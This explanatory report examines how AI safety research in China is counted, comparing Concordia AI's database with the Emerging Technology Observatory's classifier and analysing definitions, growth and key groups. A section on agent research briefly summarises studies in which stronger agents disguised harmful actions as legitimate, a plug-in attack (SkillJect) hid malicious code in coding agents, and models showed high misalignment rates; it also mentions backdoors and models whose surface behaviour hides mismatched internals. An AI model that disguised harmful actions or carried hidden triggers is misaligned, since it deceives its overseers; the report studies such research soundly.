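# Measuring AI safety research in China and outside the English-speaking world

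## What is being measured, and where to draw the line

AI safety research is meant to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. It includes work on present-day chatbots, such as how to stop one from giving out instructions for a chemical weapon, and on future systems that people might be unable to supervise. Several organizations have tried to measure how much of this research each country does, and China attracts particular interest because it is the United States' main competitor in advanced AI. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, argued that the safeguards Chinese developers choose will affect the safety of systems well beyond China.

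Observers disagree about how seriously China takes AI safety. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*, an article of October 2026, describes two opinions its author often hears. The first is that Chinese people are optimistic about technology and the Communist Party regards talk of catastrophe as Western paranoia or a plan to hold China back. The second, which gains ground whenever President Xi Jinping gives a speech on AI risk, is that China now takes the danger seriously. The article finds some evidence for each but argues that the real obstacle is money. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* recounts how the same debate resumed after the head of the American company Anthropic called on laboratories to slow down and a Chinese state newspaper dismissed the idea as self-serving. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's appearance at the 2026 World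 AI Conference in Shanghai, one contributor left open whether such signals would speed up technical safety research. Answering that question would require counts of such research from before and after the speech.

Spending targets are a second reason to count safety research, since no one can tell whether a target has been met without deciding which work counts toward it. Sheehan describes a 2023 paper in which leading Chinese and Western scientists called on large technology companies to give a third of their AI research budgets to safety. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024) reports that other prominent people in China have suggested between 10% and 20% of staff or funding.

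### Effort, papers and the safety of models

Most people asking about a country's AI safety research want to know how much effort goes into it. That includes how many people work on it, how much of their time they spend, and how much money and computing power they have. Little of this is public. Papers are public, dated and signed, so most tallies (counts of papers, people, organizations or money) start with them. But papers are an output and reflect effort only loosely. A doctoral student may write a paper on chatbot attacks in a few weeks, while a company team may spend a year testing a model and publish nothing.

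A senior vice president at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, claimed in December 2023 that nearly 20% of the technical staff on its large models worked on ethics. Zhou, Ng and Tse could not verify the figure, but they found partial support for it: Ant employees led the writing of an international standard for testing the security of language models. A count of research papers would miss that work. Ethics is also a different category from safety, so even a verified 20% would not show how many of the staff worked on safety.

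The safety of a country's models is separate from the amount of safety research it produces. Concordia AI, for which Zhou, Ng and Tse wrote, runs a public monitor that scores models directly. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* describes it as plotting capability against safety for 47 frontier models. A developer can score well by using safeguards from foreign papers, and a country with many safety researchers can still release poorly protected models if its companies ignore those researchers.

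Companies may test their models for safety without publishing the results, so counts of published results measure only disclosure. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It found published safety results for the specific model in 31 cases, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 of the models.

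### The two main counters

Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, has published reports on the state of AI safety in China since October 2023. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced the latest edition on July 14, 2026. Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, is a former investment banker and an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to his biography for a Singapore government conference, SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025).

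In the 2024 edition, Zhou, Ng and Tse state that no government or political group funds or controls Concordia AI. They disclose that it has taken consulting fees from unnamed companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and state that none of this work was connected with the report. Concordia AI is also trying to build the field it is measuring, which gives it a reason to want that field to look active. It organized China's first fellowship on AI safety and alignment, and it holds an advisory post on the safety committee of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which four central government departments oversee. The summary of Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), which features two of Concordia AI's leaders, describes Chinese work on safety and governance as much more advanced than people generally realize. But the 2024 report also contains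 many unflattering findings. For example, Zhou, Ng and Tse concluded that three Chinese developers who had published details of their safety measures appeared to have done little about frontier risks.

The other counter is the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which began in 2022 as a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers many technologies worldwide, and safety is one of its subjects. ETO acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, and earlier funding from the Musk Foundation. Semafor reported in April 2024 that CSET as a whole had received more than $100 million from Open Philanthropy, whose main backer, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, is a prominent advocate of AI safety. CSET's *Funding Policy* also lists smaller donors, including Microsoft, Google Research, Nvidia and the AI Safety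 Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Some of these donors have a stake in the results. Google and Microsoft were among the largest producers of safety papers in ETO's study, and a finding that safety makes up a small share of AI research helps anyone who wants to fund more safety research. Semafor connects Moskovitz with a movement focused on existential risk, but ETO's definition of safety covers far more than that, so ETO did not simply follow its largest funder's concerns.

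### One Chinese term for safety and security

The Chinese name for the field, 人工智能安全 (*rengong zhineng anquan*), combines "artificial intelligence" with *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security. In English, AI safety is about protecting people from what AI systems do or help others to do, while AI security is about protecting the systems themselves from attack and theft. The Chinese term covers both, as well as "content security", which includes keeping politically sensitive material out of a system's output. Sheehan and Zhou, Ng and Tse therefore write "safety/security" wherever the meaning in a Chinese source is unclear.

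A search for 人工智能安全 in a Chinese database will return papers on data protection, server defense and censorship along with papers on keeping AI under human control. It will also miss safety papers that never use the phrase, such as a study of how a language model represents beliefs. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, so the total might be high because the cybersecurity community is large, or low only because machine-learning researchers use other terms.

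The results of searching English translations depend on whether the translator chose "safety" or "security". *AI Safety in China #26*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, lists the 2026 priorities of TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. The list includes "AI application security classification and grading", "Agent safety" and "AI safety guardrails". The same Chinese word was probably used in all three, but an English search for "safety" would find only the last two. Even careful translators cannot avoid this problem entirely. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, on tests run by a Chinese government think tank, uses only "safety" in its title but refers to "Safety/Security Assessments" in the text.

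The institutions also mix the subjects. According to Zhou, Ng and Tse, a benchmark from the safety committee of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance deals mostly with content and data security but also tests whether a model demands rights for itself or shows hostility to humanity. Politics is a significant part of *anquan* too. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese regulators still focused mainly on information security and content rules. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* cites research showing that political requirements have increasingly entered the technical standards for generative AI.

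A keyword count can't show which sense of *anquan* applies, so somebody usually has to read the passage. In July 2024 the Communist Party leadership called for oversight systems to ensure AI *anquan* but did not say which dangers it meant. Sheehan inferred that it meant large-scale threats to the public, because the clause followed items on disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity, and a separate section dealt with AI-generated content. Later official commentary supported more than one reading.

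### Two definitions

Zhou, Ng and Tse decide which AI systems to include by how general they are and how much harm they could do. They include highly capable general-purpose models, with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as examples at the lower end, and narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering. They exclude low-risk narrow systems, such as the Go program AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and general models below the frontier, such as GPT-3. Concordia AI uses the term "frontier AI safety" for this scope.

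They then exclude the cybersecurity of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), data security and the physical security of AI facilities, because these protect the AI system. They also exclude lethal autonomous weapons, because the report deals with non-military risks. They keep two subjects that might be considered security: the misuse of frontier AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons, and the robustness of frontier models against adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave.

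As a practical filter, Concordia AI also required each paper on its list to study frontier models, "primarily large models or AI models for scientific research". It wanted a clearly defined set in which it could have high confidence, and it acknowledges that the filter excludes many safety-relevant papers on smaller models. It found little Chinese work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and attributes this partly to the filter, because much of that work uses models too small to qualify.

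A cutoff for what counts as a frontier model also goes out of date. GPT-3.5 was a reasonable minimum in 2024 but is far behind the leading models of 2026. Keeping that minimum now lets in almost any paper on a language model, while raising it holds new papers to a stricter test than old ones. Either way, the count can rise or fall between editions because of the cutoff rather than a change in the research.

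ETO instead defines safety research as research that focuses on ensuring that "AI systems effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real conditions of use. The concern is that a system may do well in the laboratory but badly outside it, because the data or demands differ or because someone attacks it. The definition doesn't depend on the size of the model or the scale of the harm. It covers research on credit-scoring programs that discriminate by race and on cars that fail to recognize pedestrians in snow.

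The topics that normally count include:

- robustness, explainability and the monitoring and control of AI systems;
- alignment with human values, and reward specification (making sure that a system pursues the goal its designers meant);
- unwanted bias, and methods that build a specific idea of fairness into a system;
- testing under conditions of use, staff training and some work on governance.

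ETO also requires safety to be the main subject of the article and the connection to be direct. It includes papers on making a system follow a given theory of ethics, but not papers arguing that one theory is better than another. It excludes research agendas, surveys of researchers, studies that use AI against existing problems in other fields, such as crime, and most work on privacy-preserving machine learning. Public policy research is less likely to qualify. ETO leaves out articles whose relevance is unclear.

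ETO calls the definition "broad by design" because it wanted to capture many plausible ideas of safety, and it warns readers with a narrower concern that its figures may not describe the work they have in mind. The difference in scale is large. Concordia AI's 2024 report found nearly 15 Chinese frontier papers a month, while Semafor put ETO's total at about 30,000 safety papers worldwide over five years. These figures cover different places and periods, so a ratio between them would be misleading.

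### How ETO turns its definition into a count

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) had too many AI articles for staff to read, so it trained a classifier, a program that sorts articles into safety and other work. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff first read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety research or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of the same articles. The two judgments agreed 75% of the time, even though the people making them were trained and worked from a long written definition.

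The team then added 15,000 unmarked AI articles and wrote 83 simple rules, most of which checked the title or abstract for particular words, or checked the place or date of publication. Each rule was crude on its own, so a software platform combined their results into provisional labels for the unmarked articles. The team trained a statistical model on those labels and tested it against hand-marked articles.

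In the test, the model's precision was 73.1%, which is the share of articles it flagged as safety research that really were safety research. Its recall, the share of real safety articles that it flagged, was 79.8%. If there were 1,000 real safety articles, the model would find 798 and miss 202. It would also wrongly flag about 294 others, for a total of about 1,092. That total is only 9% too high because the omissions partly offset the wrong inclusions, but more than a quarter of the articles in it are not safety research.

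That comfort depends on two conditions. The first is that the errors fall evenly across countries. If the model misses more Chinese safety papers than American ones, perhaps because they use different phrases, then the Chinese share is too low even if the world total is accurate. The documentation gives error rates for all articles together, so readers can't check this. The second condition is that the test articles resemble AI research at large, which they probably don't. ETO's published scores imply that about three in ten of the test articles were safety papers, while ETO estimates the share in AI research as a whole at about 2%. With proportionally more non-safety papers to flag by mistake, the model's precision on the full collection could well be lower than 73.1%. ETO asks readers to treat the results as estimates.

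The classifier also runs only on English-language articles, so ETO avoids the double meaning of *anquan* but misses research published only in Chinese.

### Six papers under both definitions

The table shows how the choice of definition changes the Chinese total, using six kinds of paper as examples. The numbers are invented and describe an imaginary set of 100 Chinese papers, but the verdicts come from applying each organization's published rules. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check directly. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a large language model (LLM) to break its own rules, and a jailbreak defense is a method of preventing that.

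| Kind of paper | Papers in the imaginary set | Concordia AI (2024 rules) | ETO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight of large models | 5 | In | In |
| LLM jailbreak defense | 25 | In | In |
| Political content filtering | 20 | Out | Depends on the paper |
| Small-model interpretability | 15 | Out | In |
| Algorithmic fairness | 20 | Out in most cases | In |
| Deepfake detection | 15 | In if it uses large models | Doubtful |

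Research on oversight and jailbreak defense is easy to classify. Concordia AI excludes interpretability work on small models, but ETO includes it because explainability is on its list. Concordia AI also leaves out work on fairness in lending or hiring programs, because it is neither a frontier subject nor about a dangerous capability. A study of bias in a large model would be harder to classify.

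Political content filtering is harder to classify. Concordia AI treats content security as separate from frontier safety, so it would not count a paper on keeping forbidden topics out of a chatbot's answers. Yet Zhou, Ng and Tse discuss, under value alignment, a benchmark from Shanghai AI Lab that tests models for both harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony. Some papers therefore contain work on both sides of the line. Under ETO's definition, the answer depends largely on what the system is intended to do. If a provider intends its chatbot to avoid certain subjects, a method that makes it do so reliably helps it perform its intended function, so the paper seems to qualify. A paper on a program that finds forbidden posts written by human users would not, because that program is more like ETO's example of AI for crime prevention.

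ETO's definition is broader than Concordia AI's, but it may leave out deepfake detection, which Concordia AI includes. Concordia AI puts this work under "systemic safety", its heading for broader risks that involve AI, as long as it concerns large models. ETO excludes AI tools for problems that exist independently in other fields. That exclusion does not clearly apply to deepfakes, which are themselves a product of AI. But the deception is hard to call a side effect, because a deepfake generator that deceives people is often doing what its user intended.

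Under Concordia AI's rules, the imaginary researchers have produced 30 safety papers if none of the deepfake work uses large models, and 45 if all of it does. Under ETO's definition, the same researchers have produced 65 without the two doubtful kinds of paper and 100 with them.

The choice of definition also changes comparisons between countries. Suppose a second country also has 100 papers: 20 on oversight, 30 on jailbreak defense, 15 on small-model interpretability, 30 on fairness, 5 on deepfakes and none on political filtering. Under the narrow definition, with doubtful papers excluded, China has 30 papers and the second country has 50, so China's output is 60% of the other country's. Under the broad definition, with doubtful papers included, each country has 100. Half of China's increase comes from papers on political filtering and deepfake detection, which many readers would not expect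 the count to include.

### Which line to use

The main argument for drawing the line narrowly is that it fits the question people usually ask. Those who dispute whether China takes AI risk seriously mostly have catastrophe in mind, and a thousand papers on fair lending would not be evidence either way. A narrow set is also small enough for people to read, which matters when the key Chinese term is ambiguous. It also prevents a state's control of political speech from raising its safety score.

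Defenders of a broad line can reply that a narrow one favors one side of a dispute over which harms deserve attention. Sheehan notes that some people in AI policy regard speculative catastrophes as a distraction from present harms such as biased sentencing algorithms, and excluding fairness research in effect rejects their view. A broad line also removes the need to guess which research will matter for advanced systems. Several people whom the Asia Society met at the 2026 Shanghai conference argued that American restrictions on computing power leave Chinese laboratories with fewer resources for testing. If they are right, a rule that counts only work on large models partly measures which laboratories have the computing power to run them.

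For the dispute over catastrophic risk, the narrow definition seems better, except for its filter on model size. Zhou, Ng and Tse adopted that filter to keep their dataset clean, but they say it also removes relevant research. Someone starting a new count could avoid part of the problem by recording each paper's subject, the kind of model it studies and the harm it is meant to prevent before deciding which papers to count. The narrow and broad totals could then come from the same set of papers, and readers who objected to how deepfakes or political filtering were treated could exclude those papers.

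## Collecting Chinese safety papers: Concordia AI's method and results

Concordia AI takes its figures on Chinese research from a public database compiled by its staff. By spring 2026 the database held over 700 papers from April 2023 to November 2025, according to the Concordia AI newsletter issue *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). *The Economist* has cited the database, and Concordia AI's reports reach people with influence over policy. Tse gave the first edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, from October 2023, to other guests at the British government's AI Safety Summit. Concordia AI also briefed more than a dozen organizations on the report, including the Brookings Institution and Google DeepMind.

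Further editions followed in May 2024, 2025 and July 2026. The latest covers July 2025 to June 2026 and was written by Gabriel Wagner, Erik Lindblad, Kwan Yee Ng and Tse, according to the show notes of The Cognitive Revolution. Concordia AI released it with a companion website for exploring the papers and research groups in the database.

### The procedure

The 2024 edition gives the method in outline and refers readers to a "Guide" tab in the database for the rest. Someone who wanted to repeat the count would do the following:

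1. Collect preprints (papers that researchers put online before peer review) and published papers on frontier AI safety, starting from April 2023.
2. Keep those with "substantial contribution from Chinese authors".
3. Keep only papers that study frontier models.
4. Sort the remaining papers by research direction.
5. Write down the last two or three authors of each paper.
6. List as a key research group any group with at least one researcher who holds such a place on three or more papers.

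The outline does not specify where to search or how large a contribution must be to count as substantial. Anyone repeating the work would have to take both rules from the guide or set their own in advance. They would also need a rule for dates, since a preprint often appears months before a conference accepts the paper, and counting both versions would inflate the total.

Concordia AI's examples suggest what it counts as a Chinese paper. *The State of AI Safety in China* includes Microsoft Research Asia, part of an American company, among the groups it discusses. It also includes a team from the Chinese company ByteDance, although Concordia AI left ByteDance Research off its map of Chinese cities because researchers in the United States had done the work. Microsoft's team seems to qualify by location and ByteDance's by ownership, so a count that required both would exclude both teams. The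 notable papers also include one by an international team that included a professor from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, so Chinese researchers evidently need not be in the majority.

Concordia AI has also varied its wording of the test for including papers. In 2024 it wrote of contributions from "Chinese authors", but its review of that year says the database covers papers by "Chinese institutions". The spring 2026 newsletter returned to "Chinese authors". These groups differ. A Chinese citizen teaching in California is a Chinese author at an American institution. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, attended the launch of the new AI safety hub at Tsinghua University in Beijing and reported that a European professor on its board is taking a post there. His future papers would count by institution but not by nationality. Concordia AI may have applied one rule throughout and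 described it loosely, but a small change in the rule could add or remove many papers, because Chinese researchers abroad and at home often write together.

### Sorting the papers by subject

Concordia AI adapted its research directions from several works by the American researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors. It uses six:

- alignment, which means controlling what AI systems tend to do and making their actions benefit society, as in a Fudan University method for teaching agents social norms;
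- robustness, or resilience to outside disturbance, as in a study of how altered images could fool Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V;
- systemic safety, which takes in cyberattacks, scientific misuse and watermarking as well as deepfake detection;
- monitoring through evaluations, which look for dangerous new capabilities, as in a Shanghai AI Lab benchmark with more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological harm and malware;
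- monitoring through interpretability;
- other monitoring, such as work on trojans (hidden triggers that change a model's behavior) and on calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy).

Some of these headings overlap. *The State of AI Safety in China* puts backdoor attacks under robustness and trojans under other monitoring, though the two are nearly the same thing. Unlearning, which removes particular knowledge from a trained model, comes under alignment, but by the end of 2024 several groups were using it to defend against jailbreaks, which Concordia AI places under robustness. Two careful people could therefore sort the same papers differently, so a shift of a few percentage points between alignment and robustness would mean little.

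Research on agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers, makes the sorting harder. Concordia AI described a "flood" of such papers in spring 2026 and summarized a few:

- AutoControl Arena, from Fudan University, builds safety tests automatically. Ordinary computer code runs the files and databases, which have to stay consistent, while a language model supplies the dialogue. Weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, and stronger ones disguised harmful actions as legitimate.
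- SkillJect is a method of attack that hides malicious code in the plug-ins of coding agents. It succeeded 95% of the time across four models, against 11% for a simpler attack.
- Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave ten leading models dilemmas in which only a malicious action would complete the task. Eight of the ten had misalignment rates above 65%.
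- AIR, from Tianjin University, handles failures after they happen. It detects the incident, guides the agent through containment and recovery, and writes a new rule to block similar failures.

AutoControl Arena belongs under evaluations and SkillJect under robustness. The study of dilemmas could go under evaluations, because it is a test, or under alignment, because it concerns what models tend to do. None of the six headings fits AIR well.

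### How the leading topics changed

The October 2023 edition described Chinese laboratories as working mostly on variants of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training then favors the answers they prefer. It also reported internationally notable research on robustness and extensive work on interpretability, especially for programs that recognize images. Safety tests existed for Chinese language models but did not cover dangerous capabilities.

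In May 2024 alignment was the largest subject in the new dataset, and interpretability was scarce. The filter on model size probably explains most of the decline in interpretability since the earlier edition, so the decline doesn't show that Chinese researchers gave up on the subject. The two interpretability examples in *The State of AI Safety in China* are a Peking University study that read a language model's "belief statuses" from its internal activity and a University of Hong Kong project to design a model that people could fully explain mathematically.

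Evaluations also changed. A benchmark from Tianjin University tested for power-seeking and self-awareness, and the Shanghai AI Lab benchmark covered biological and chemical harm. The 2023 edition had found no focus on these topics. The filter cannot explain this difference, because the earlier tests were also for language models.

Concordia AI found that alignment and robustness were still the dominant topics at the end of 2024. Interpretability papers remained a small part of the total, but their number and share had both grown. In the new papers, researchers looked for the "neurons", layers or attention heads (components that determine which parts of a text a model draws on) that produce safe behavior. Seventeen of the roughly 200 papers that year, or about 8%, had "agent" in the title.

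After browsing the companion site in 2026, Labenz also thought that interpretability was on the rise. He picked out two papers from that March. One, from Shanghai AI Lab, is about models that behave well on the surface while their internal representations still don't match that behavior. The other, SafeSeek, tries to locate the parts of a model responsible for safety. Two selected papers can't establish what share of the research is on interpretability, but they show that the research now includes questions close to those that concern American safety researchers.

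### The monthly counts

| Period | Papers a month | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 | 2024 edition |
| November 2023 to April 2024 | Nearly 15 | 2024 edition |
| January to mid-December 2024 | 18 | Concordia AI's review of 2024 |
| Mid-December 2024 to November 2025 | About 37 | Calculated from the database total |
| Mid-2026 | 50 to 60 | Labenz's reading of the companion site |

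The 2024 edition describes its periods only as the past six months and the seven months before that. The dates in the table are counted forward from April 2023, when the dataset begins.

The figure of 37 papers a month is calculated from Concordia AI's monthly averages and a later total. Concordia AI gave averages of about seven papers a month for 2023 and 18 for 2024. Counting nine months of 2023 and eleven and a half months of 2024, that comes to about 270 papers by mid-December 2024. The database later held at least 700 papers up to November 2025, so Chinese researchers seem to have produced about 430 more in eleven and a half months, or 37 a month. If Concordia AI had meanwhile found 50 older papers and added them to earlier months, the rate for 2025 would be about 33.

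The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from two versions of the database, and they agree fairly well. A monthly average of six papers from April to October 2023 and seven for the year implies about ten or eleven a month in November and December. The average of nearly 15 a month from November to April then implies about 17 a month in the first four months of 2024. That is close to the average of 18 for all of 2024, and it fits Concordia AI's observation that output was steady during the year. Rounding makes each estimate quite imprecise, but there is no sign that Concordia AI greatly revised its early counts.

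Output more than doubled in the winter of 2023–24 and then stayed level for most of a year. It doubled again after early 2025, when Concordia AI suggested that interest might have leveled off but that new fields such as agents could speed it up again.

Labenz gave a lower starting figure, saying that researchers were publishing "literally just a couple papers a month" in 2023 and that output had since risen more than tenfold. An average of six a month is compatible with two or three papers in April or May 2023, when the series starts, but not with a couple a month for the year. The later figure of 50 to 60 papers is eight to ten times a base of six, or 25 to 30 times a base of two.

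The middle of the first period is July 2023, about 35 months before June 2026. If output rose from 6 to 55 papers a month over those 35 months, it multiplied by about 2.1 each year and doubled roughly every 11 months. Using 50 or 60 instead of 55 changes the doubling time by about half a month. Recent growth looks slower than this average, since output rose 35% to 60%, from 37 a month in 2025 to between 50 and 60 a year later. But the figure of 50 to 60 is one visitor's reading of a website, and a few busy months before a conference deadline could have raised it.

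### Does safety research outpace the rest?

These counts don't show safety papers as a share of all Chinese research on large models, which also expanded after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Concordia AI includes only papers that study frontier models, and in early 2023 few people anywhere had had time to write one. Some of the later increase would therefore have happened even if researchers' interest in safety had stayed the same.

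The monthly count of safety papers rose about ninefold, from six in mid-2023 to 55 in mid-2026, so safety's share of Chinese papers on large models rose only if the total grew by less than that. If, to use invented totals, Chinese researchers published 300 large-model papers a month in mid-2023 and 2,750 in mid-2026, the share stayed at 2%. Someone could measure the change by applying Concordia AI's rules to random samples of Chinese large-model papers from a few months in each year and comparing the shares. Until then, the monthly counts support the claim that China produces far more frontier safety research than it did, but not the claim that Chinese AI researchers devote more of their attention to it.

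Concordia AI found that forums on safety and governance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai rose from 10 of 133 (7.5%) in 2023 to 15 of 107 (14%) in 2024. Concordia AI itself ran one of the 2024 forums. The Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing had no safety or governance sessions among its AI forums in either year. The Shanghai figures suggest that safety received a larger share of the event's attention in 2024, though they mix governance with technical work and reflect the choices of organizers more than those of researchers.

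A better search can also make the number of papers appear to grow. Concordia AI's staff may know more researchers than they did in 2023, and researchers who have heard of the database may send in their papers. If the staff applied each improvement to earlier months too, it would not distort the trend. Labenz's description suggests that the site still shows very few papers for 2023, either because there were few to find or because nobody went back to look for more. Running the present search on the months from April to October 2023 would settle this. If it found ten papers a month instead of six, the increase since then would be about five-and-a-half-fold instead of ninefold.

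### Anchor authors and key groups

Machine learning papers usually list the student who did most of the work first and the head of the laboratory last. Concordia AI therefore treats the last two or three authors as the people who probably guided the research, and calls them anchor authors.

The convention works less well for papers with few authors. If a paper has three, all of them could be anchors, including the student. It also works less well at large institutes, where a director may be listed last on papers that someone else supervised. One paper can also count toward several groups. If its last three authors come from Fudan University, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, the paper counts as one of the three that each group needs.

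The threshold applies to individuals rather than the whole group. A laboratory qualifies if one professor has guided three safety papers, but not if four professors have guided two each, for a total of eight. The rule favors groups with a committed leader over those where interest is widespread. This is defensible if the purpose is to find people to contact, but less so if the number of groups is meant to show how far safety research has spread.

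Concordia AI listed 13 groups in October 2023 and 11 in May 2024. It removed five for lack of recent publications, merged two at Tsinghua University because Professor Huang Minlie led the relevant work at both, and added four. It attributes the fall to a new, much stricter requirement that groups have three frontier safety papers from the past year. It also says its data showed more groups taking an interest. Because the two counts used different rules, the decline doesn't show whether activity rose or fell.

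The count rose to 24 by December 2024. Concordia AI noted that monthly output had been steady and suggested that more researchers might be making frontier safety their main subject. The rise could also reflect the database's longer coverage, which grew from about 13 months and 130 papers in May to about 20 months and 270 papers in December. If the threshold of three applied to the whole database, groups that published at an unchanged pace would have crossed it over time, and none would have dropped out.

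A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Imagine 100 researchers who each guide an average of one safety paper a year, with the papers falling at random. The number each has guided follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for independent events that occur at a steady rate. If the average so far is *m* papers, the share of researchers with at least three is

1 − e^(−*m*) (1 + *m* + *m*²/2).

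After one year, when *m* is 1, about 8 of the 100 groups have reached three papers. After two years 32 have, and after four years 76, even though the publication rate hasn't changed. The count rises in the same way within a single year if every group's output doubles or quadruples. With a fixed threshold, the number of qualifying groups therefore grows faster than the number of papers at first, then levels off when nearly every group working on the subject has qualified.

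Real researchers differ in output much more than this, and the actual count only doubled when the number of papers doubled. Because the count grew in step with the papers, the rise to 24 is still weak evidence that anyone's priorities changed. In *Chinese AI*, an October 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Tse said the 2025 edition had documented about 31 groups that had published "a few papers" on safety, but he gave no threshold. An increase of about seven is modest for a period in which papers were accumulating quickly. Concordia AI may have tightened the rule or limited it to recent papers, or most of the active professors may already have been on the list.

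Tse also said that Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong had the most groups. In 2024 the groups had been mainly in Beijing and Shanghai. Most of the groups were at universities, and university laboratories also accounted for most of the increase in late 2024.

Concordia AI would have to count papers over the same length of time in each edition, such as the last 12 months, to make the number of groups comparable. Even then, a threshold of three papers a year is much easier to meet in a field that produces 55 papers a month than in one that produces six. Publishing the number of groups with at least three, five and ten papers would let readers see whether more groups were publishing heavily or just meeting the lowest threshold.

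### Signs of quality

Counting papers gives a careful experiment the same weight as a hurried one. In 2024, Concordia AI tried to correct for this by looking at the anchor authors' past honors. It considered self-reported best-paper awards or nominations at nine leading machine-learning conferences, and inclusion on a list of the world's most cited scientists that Stanford University researchers compile with the publisher Elsevier. The list covers roughly the top 2% of each subfield.

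Six of the 11 groups had an anchor author with a conference honor, and seven had one on the Stanford list. Eight groups had at least one of the two, so five had both. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI takes this as a sign that the groups' future safety research will likely be of high quality. It concedes that the measures are "incomplete and lagging" but defends them as standard in the field.

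The lag is a serious problem here because the citation data stopped at the end of 2022 and the dataset begins in April 2023, so no paper in the dataset could have helped its author onto the list. The list shows that senior people with strong records in other subjects had begun to put their names on safety papers. This is of some interest because a well-known professor can attract students and money to a subject. But a professor with thousands of citations for work on machine translation may be new to safety research.

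A group also counts if only one member qualifies, which favors large groups. Concordia AI doesn't compare the safety groups with other machine-learning groups. If eight of every 11 prominent Chinese machine-learning laboratories have someone with one of these honors, the safety groups are typical. This seems quite possible, since the safety groups are mostly at leading universities.

The same edition mentions that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, included a paper on unlearning by ByteDance's team in its list of the best machine-learning safety papers of 2023. This is a more direct sign of quality because a knowledgeable outside body judged the safety paper itself. It is only one paper, but reviewers could extend the method by grading a random sample from the database without seeing the authors' names or countries.

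Labenz thought he could match nearly every Chinese paper he looked at with a similar American one, and the speakers at the Tsinghua launch cited American and British safety organizations as inspiration. Similar topics show that researchers are reading each other's work, but not that the results are sound. Labenz said he had not studied SafeSeek and could not judge it.

### When the counter takes part

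Concordia AI has a stake in the field's growth beyond its fellowship and consulting. On The Cognitive Revolution, Tse described three kinds of work: contributing to Chinese safety standards and advising government bodies, helping AI companies and laboratories write safety frameworks, and bringing together experts from different countries. In 2026 Concordia AI joined the AI safety working group of TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. Tse has also written a *Time* article titled "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.", and a rising count of papers supports the argument in that title.

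Concordia AI also works with people whose papers it counts. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that Shanghai AI Lab, one of the key research groups, published a framework for managing frontier AI risks in partnership with Concordia AI. Concordia AI's staff also contributed to a companion study that tested more than 20 models. If that study is in the database, they have added to the total themselves. One paper among 700 would not matter, but the risk is greater in borderline cases, where someone has to decide whether a colleague's paper is really about safety or whether a contribution is substantial.

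Concordia AI's record gives some reason to trust it. It published a fall in the number of groups when it could have kept the old list, and it suggested that interest had leveled off when it could have offered a more enthusiastic reading. Its closeness to the field also prevents mistakes, such as counting Huang's two units at Tsinghua separately, as an outsider working from the addresses on papers probably would have. ChinaTalk argues that independent safety work in China has almost no money, but still describes technical safety research there as continuing to grow. That supports the direction of the trend, provided the article did not take it from Concordia AI.

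None of this measures how consistently the staff apply their rules. Unlike the Emerging Technology Observatory, Concordia AI does not report in its 2024 outline how often two readers agree about the same papers. Because the list of papers is public, someone else could measure this. Two readers with no ties to Concordia AI could take 100 papers from the database, mix in 100 Chinese papers on large models that are not in it, and judge which ones met the written rules without knowing which came from the database. The monthly counts would be too high if the readers rejected many of the database's papers, and too low if they accepted many of the others.

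## Testing how much a tally misses

In mid-July 2026 Tsinghua University's College of AI held a day of speeches and research talks in Beijing to open an AI safety hub. Labenz, who attended, looked for English-language coverage of the launch and found none. According to the show notes of The Cognitive Revolution, a further search in English and Chinese found only Tsinghua's own Chinese-language announcement.

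The organizers were hoping for an international audience, and some of the speeches were in English. Speakers said they had counted about 16 such hubs worldwide, and named Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI as the ones they wanted to match. They plan to bring foreign researchers to Beijing for residencies and to pay for Chinese students to visit hubs abroad.

Tsinghua University posted news of the launch on its Chinese news page on July 21, about a week after the event. The hub's name, 清智人工智能安全枢纽, could be translated as either "Qingzhi AI Safety Hub" or "Qingzhi AI Security Hub", so an outsider would have to guess what to search for. They might also find the wrong hub, because Tsinghua and the United Nations University had opened another one in Beijing that spring, for "ethical and responsible" AI. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *United Nations University and Tsinghua University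 Launch the UNU Hub* (2026) announced that one in English.

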